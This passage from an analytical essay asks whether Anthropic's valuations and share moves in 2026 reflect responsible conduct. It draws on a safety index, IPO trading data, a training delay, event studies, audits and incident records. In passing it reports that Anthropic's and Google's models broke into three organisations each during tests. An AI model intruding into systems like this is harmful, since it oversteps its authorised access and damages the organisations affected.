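The company with the best grade is also the most valuable if you use the fully diluted figure, but the company with an F is the most valuable if you count only the shares Anthropic has already issued. A relationship that depends on this choice is weak evidence. Three companies can be ranked in only six ways, so even a perfect match between grades and valuations would happen by chance one time in six.

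SpaceX is mainly known for rockets and satellites, and xAI has no share price of its own. SpaceX's investors may have ignored xAI's safety record, or disliked it and bought the shares for the rockets. The valuation is also out of date, because SpaceX's shares fell below their offer price about a month after the listing.

Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems. Anthropic also got a C+ in the institute's July 2025 index, when its latest valuation was $61.5 billion. Its valuation rose almost sixteenfold by the following May, and its grade stayed the same. The 2026 index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI became far more valuable in the months when they did so.

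The index is open to dispute. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Companies that publish more tend to score better, even though disclosing a risk does not remove it. The panel includes Sneha Revanur, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, co-founded the institute but was not on the panel. eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. The index covers evidence only up to 3 June, before the summer's break-ins.

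Anthropic's first place in the index is only modest praise, since no company scored above a C− for its plans to prevent the worst disasters. The Future of Life Institute, which runs the index, clearly doesn't think market forces are enough to make companies act safely. It says competition "may reward profits over safety" and that it publishes the grades to put reputational pressure on companies.

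### Prices around the safety decisions of 2026

If investors rewarded responsible decisions, Anthropic's valuation should have changed after its most important ones. But the effects of two very different decisions are hard to separate. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, and three days later the government began to punish it for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion earlier that month, and they valued it at $965 billion in May. One new price three months later can't show whether they were rewarding the refusal, as a supporter could say, or were relieved about the promise, as a critic could say. Anthropic's revenue run rate also more than tripled between the two rounds, and investors paid about a quarter less for each dollar of it. If they rewarded either decision, the effect was too small to outweigh whatever made them pay less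 per dollar of revenue.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) measured daily price movements in several groups of other companies' shares around Anthropic-related news, including on 24 February, the day Anthropic changed its safety policy. The sharpest falls were among technology service companies whose income was most threatened by faster modernisation of old software. The study calls its results exploratory, but they suggest that investors were paying attention to how Claude could affect other companies' businesses on 24 February.

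The summer's incidents did not bring Anthropic's valuation down. On 30 July the company announced that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. By mid-August its valuation had reached $2 trillion, about double the May figure, according to Yeni Şafak. By October it had fallen to about $1.5 trillion, but the explanations offered were slower growth and falling AI prices. Anthropic was still private, so these figures were estimates rather than stock market prices.

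### The first two weeks of trading

Once the shares were listed, their price changed every day, and by far more than anyone could explain by changes in Anthropic's conduct.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Other news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November | $97.17 at close | First day of trading; the Nasdaq Composite index falls 2.3% |
| 20 November | $87.28 during the day | Nvidia and SpaceX each fall about 6% |
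| 24 November | $82.78 in early trading | First time below the $83 offer price |
| 25 November | $73.85 at its lowest | – |
| 27 November | $91.88 at close | – |
| 30 November | $106.45 at close | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model |
| 3 December | $121.04 at close | Record high of $122.18 during the day |

The figures come from CNA, Reuters, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* and UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

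Analysts gave several explanations for the fall. Technology shares were falling generally, and the main American indexes had dropped far enough for traders to call it a correction. Peter Andersen, who runs an investment firm, thought the offer price had been too high. Fiona Cincotta of the brokerage StoneX worried that slower construction of data centres would hold back Anthropic's growth. The Straits Times also listed rising interest rates, sales by insiders and cheaper open models. Robert Pavlik of Dakota Wealth told Reuters that investors were sceptical of the market but saw nothing wrong with the company.

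A broad sell-off can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also missed a rally in AI shares on 23 November. There was also bad news about safety on 24 November, when Axios reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. But Anthropic's shares had already been falling for several days when they dropped below $83 in early trading that day, and none of the analysts quoted on the fall mentioned safety. If the report frightened investors, they recovered quickly, because the shares began a six-day rally on 25 November.

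A falling price is weak evidence of irresponsibility. In the original Bayesian example, 40 of the responsible companies and 50 of the irresponsible ones saw no large rise, so learning that a company had no large rise lowers the probability that it is responsible only from 50% to 44%. Anthropic's shares lost 24% between their first close and their low on 25 November, then gained 65% in eight days. The company's conduct could not plausibly have changed enough in that time to explain both moves.

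A falling valuation can even be a sign of responsible conduct. If a company refuses to release a profitable model and investors believe it will stick to that decision, its shares should fall. When shares fall immediately after an accident, the accident itself is the evidence of carelessness, and the size of the fall reflects how much money investors expect shareholders to lose.

### The day Anthropic announced a delay

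On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares were up about 7% soon after the market opened. They closed 15.9% higher, adding about $190 billion to the company's market value.

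This is the best piece of evidence that investors reward caution, but it is weak. Rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them, but a few days later UA.News reported that Anthropic had said its models could solve mathematical problems related to advanced encryption. Investors who believed the rumours may have bought because Claude seemed more capable than they had thought. They may even have taken the delay as a sign that the rumours were true.

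Index funds were also buying, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. More than half of the day's gain came after the opening. The investment bank Baird published its first report on Anthropic the same day, with a share-price target of $125. That probably mattered less, because three other brokers had published favourable first reports on 24 November, with targets as high as $150, and the shares fell anyway, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. The rally had also begun before the delay, and by the Friday before, the price had risen 24% from its low. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) mentions another reason for buying, Anthropic's upcoming addition to the Nasdaq-100 index.

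Even if investors disliked the delay, their reaction would have been too small to detect in the share price. A six-week delay would cost about $4.5 billion in sales, based on the earlier rough upper estimate of about $3 billion a month. That is less than half a percent of the company's value, and the shares often moved by 10% in a day. The cost could be larger if customers switched to a competitor for good, but the delay would probably have to last much longer for investors' reaction to stand out.

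The price rise does make it less plausible that a company is certain to be punished for announcing a short delay for safety reasons. Anthropic's directors can point to 30 November the next time someone warns them of this.

### What event studies have found

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of one piece of news from other influences on a share price. They estimate how the share would have moved without the news, usually from its past relationship with a market index, and subtract this from the actual movement. Suppose a share normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market falls 2%, the share would be expected to fall 3%. If it falls 8% instead, the "abnormal return" is -5 percentage points. Researchers then average the abnormal returns over many companies and a few days around each event.

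Nobody could run a proper event study of Anthropic's delay, because the shares had traded on only six earlier days. Another problem is that news about leading AI companies can move the index itself, as Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns. If an accident at Anthropic frightened investors so much that all technology shares fell, an event study would attribute part of Anthropic's loss to the market and underestimate the effect of the accident.

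In the most relevant study, *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The companies lost value on average, and small companies lost more than large ones. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. These losses give companies a financial reason to avoid visible failures, especially the kind that customers notice first.

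*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found a much larger average loss of 21%, but it covered only five companies, so one disastrous case could account for most of that loss. Research on hacking, where there are more cases, suggests caution. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* looked at incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found no significant effect across the market. Earlier studies had found one, but the new study accounted for the fact that share prices become more volatile around such events and that different companies' shares tend to move together. Ignoring either can make chance movements look like a real effect.

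Investors do respond to better models. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) ranked companies by how closely their shares followed growth in the use of AI. In the five days around the release of a new model from a leading developer, the shares that followed this growth most closely gained 1.7% more than those that followed it least. After they adjusted for other known influences on share prices, the difference was 0.9%, and the evidence for it was weaker.

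Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, asked whether investors demand higher returns from companies more exposed to news about AI risks. Shen sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 into seven kinds of risk. Only misinformation had a reliable effect on returns, and peaks in that news mostly coincided with new AI laws and policies, so investors may have been reacting to regulation. Shen couldn't test whether investors care about unsafe or unreliable AI systems, the risk that matters most here, because the articles did not yield a usable measure of news about it.

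These studies show that investors punish some visible failures and reward new capabilities, but none measures what happens to a frontier developer's shares when it becomes more careful. Both a careful, capable company and a careless one that hasn't yet had a serious accident can do well in such a market.

### Better evidence than a share price

Good evidence of responsible conduct is hard for a careless company to produce. Suppose 30% of responsible companies and 5% of irresponsible ones would turn down a very profitable deal for safety reasons. Seeing a company do so would raise the estimated chance that it is responsible from 50% to 86%. Not seeing it would lower the estimate only to 42%, because most responsible companies never face such a choice. Anthropic's best example of this kind of evidence is its refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

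Pauses are harder to interpret than refusals. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may have been true, but a company that didn't want to pause would say the same thing. A pause can be a sign of responsibility, earlier carelessness, or both, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing what went wrong.

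Incident records help in judging a company's conduct, but counting incidents alone can be misleading. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases from July to September 2026. Anthropic and Google each reported that their models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs and announced them itself. Google's happened in May, and it disclosed them in September after The Wall Street Journal asked. The count is the same, but Anthropic's conduct looks better. A developer that never checks its records would have no incidents to report, so it is more useful to know how many tests a developer reviewed and how soon it told the victims.

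Outside audits are the best way to find out whether a company looks for problems. METR's review showed how much Anthropic's development had sped up, which no one could have learned from a valuation, though fewer redactions would have made the review stronger evidence. Audits are most informative when the auditor chooses what to examine and can publish bad news.

The opinions of independent safety researchers deserve some weight too. Nolan reports that several prominent ones have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they think it has pushed the industry towards AI that builds its own successors. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared just before the listing that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These critics may be wrong, and some oppose building such systems at all. But they know more about the dangers than most shareholders, and their opinion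 of the company worsened while its valuation rose.

Anthropic's latest promises are specific enough to check. Amodei said the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. An auditor could confirm whether the staff have moved and whether the company waits the full 14 days when a competitor has just released a better model. The delayed training run will be an earlier test, because Amodei promised to extend the six-week delay if safety had not improved enough by January. If training starts then without any explanation of what improved, the delay will be much weaker evidence of caution.
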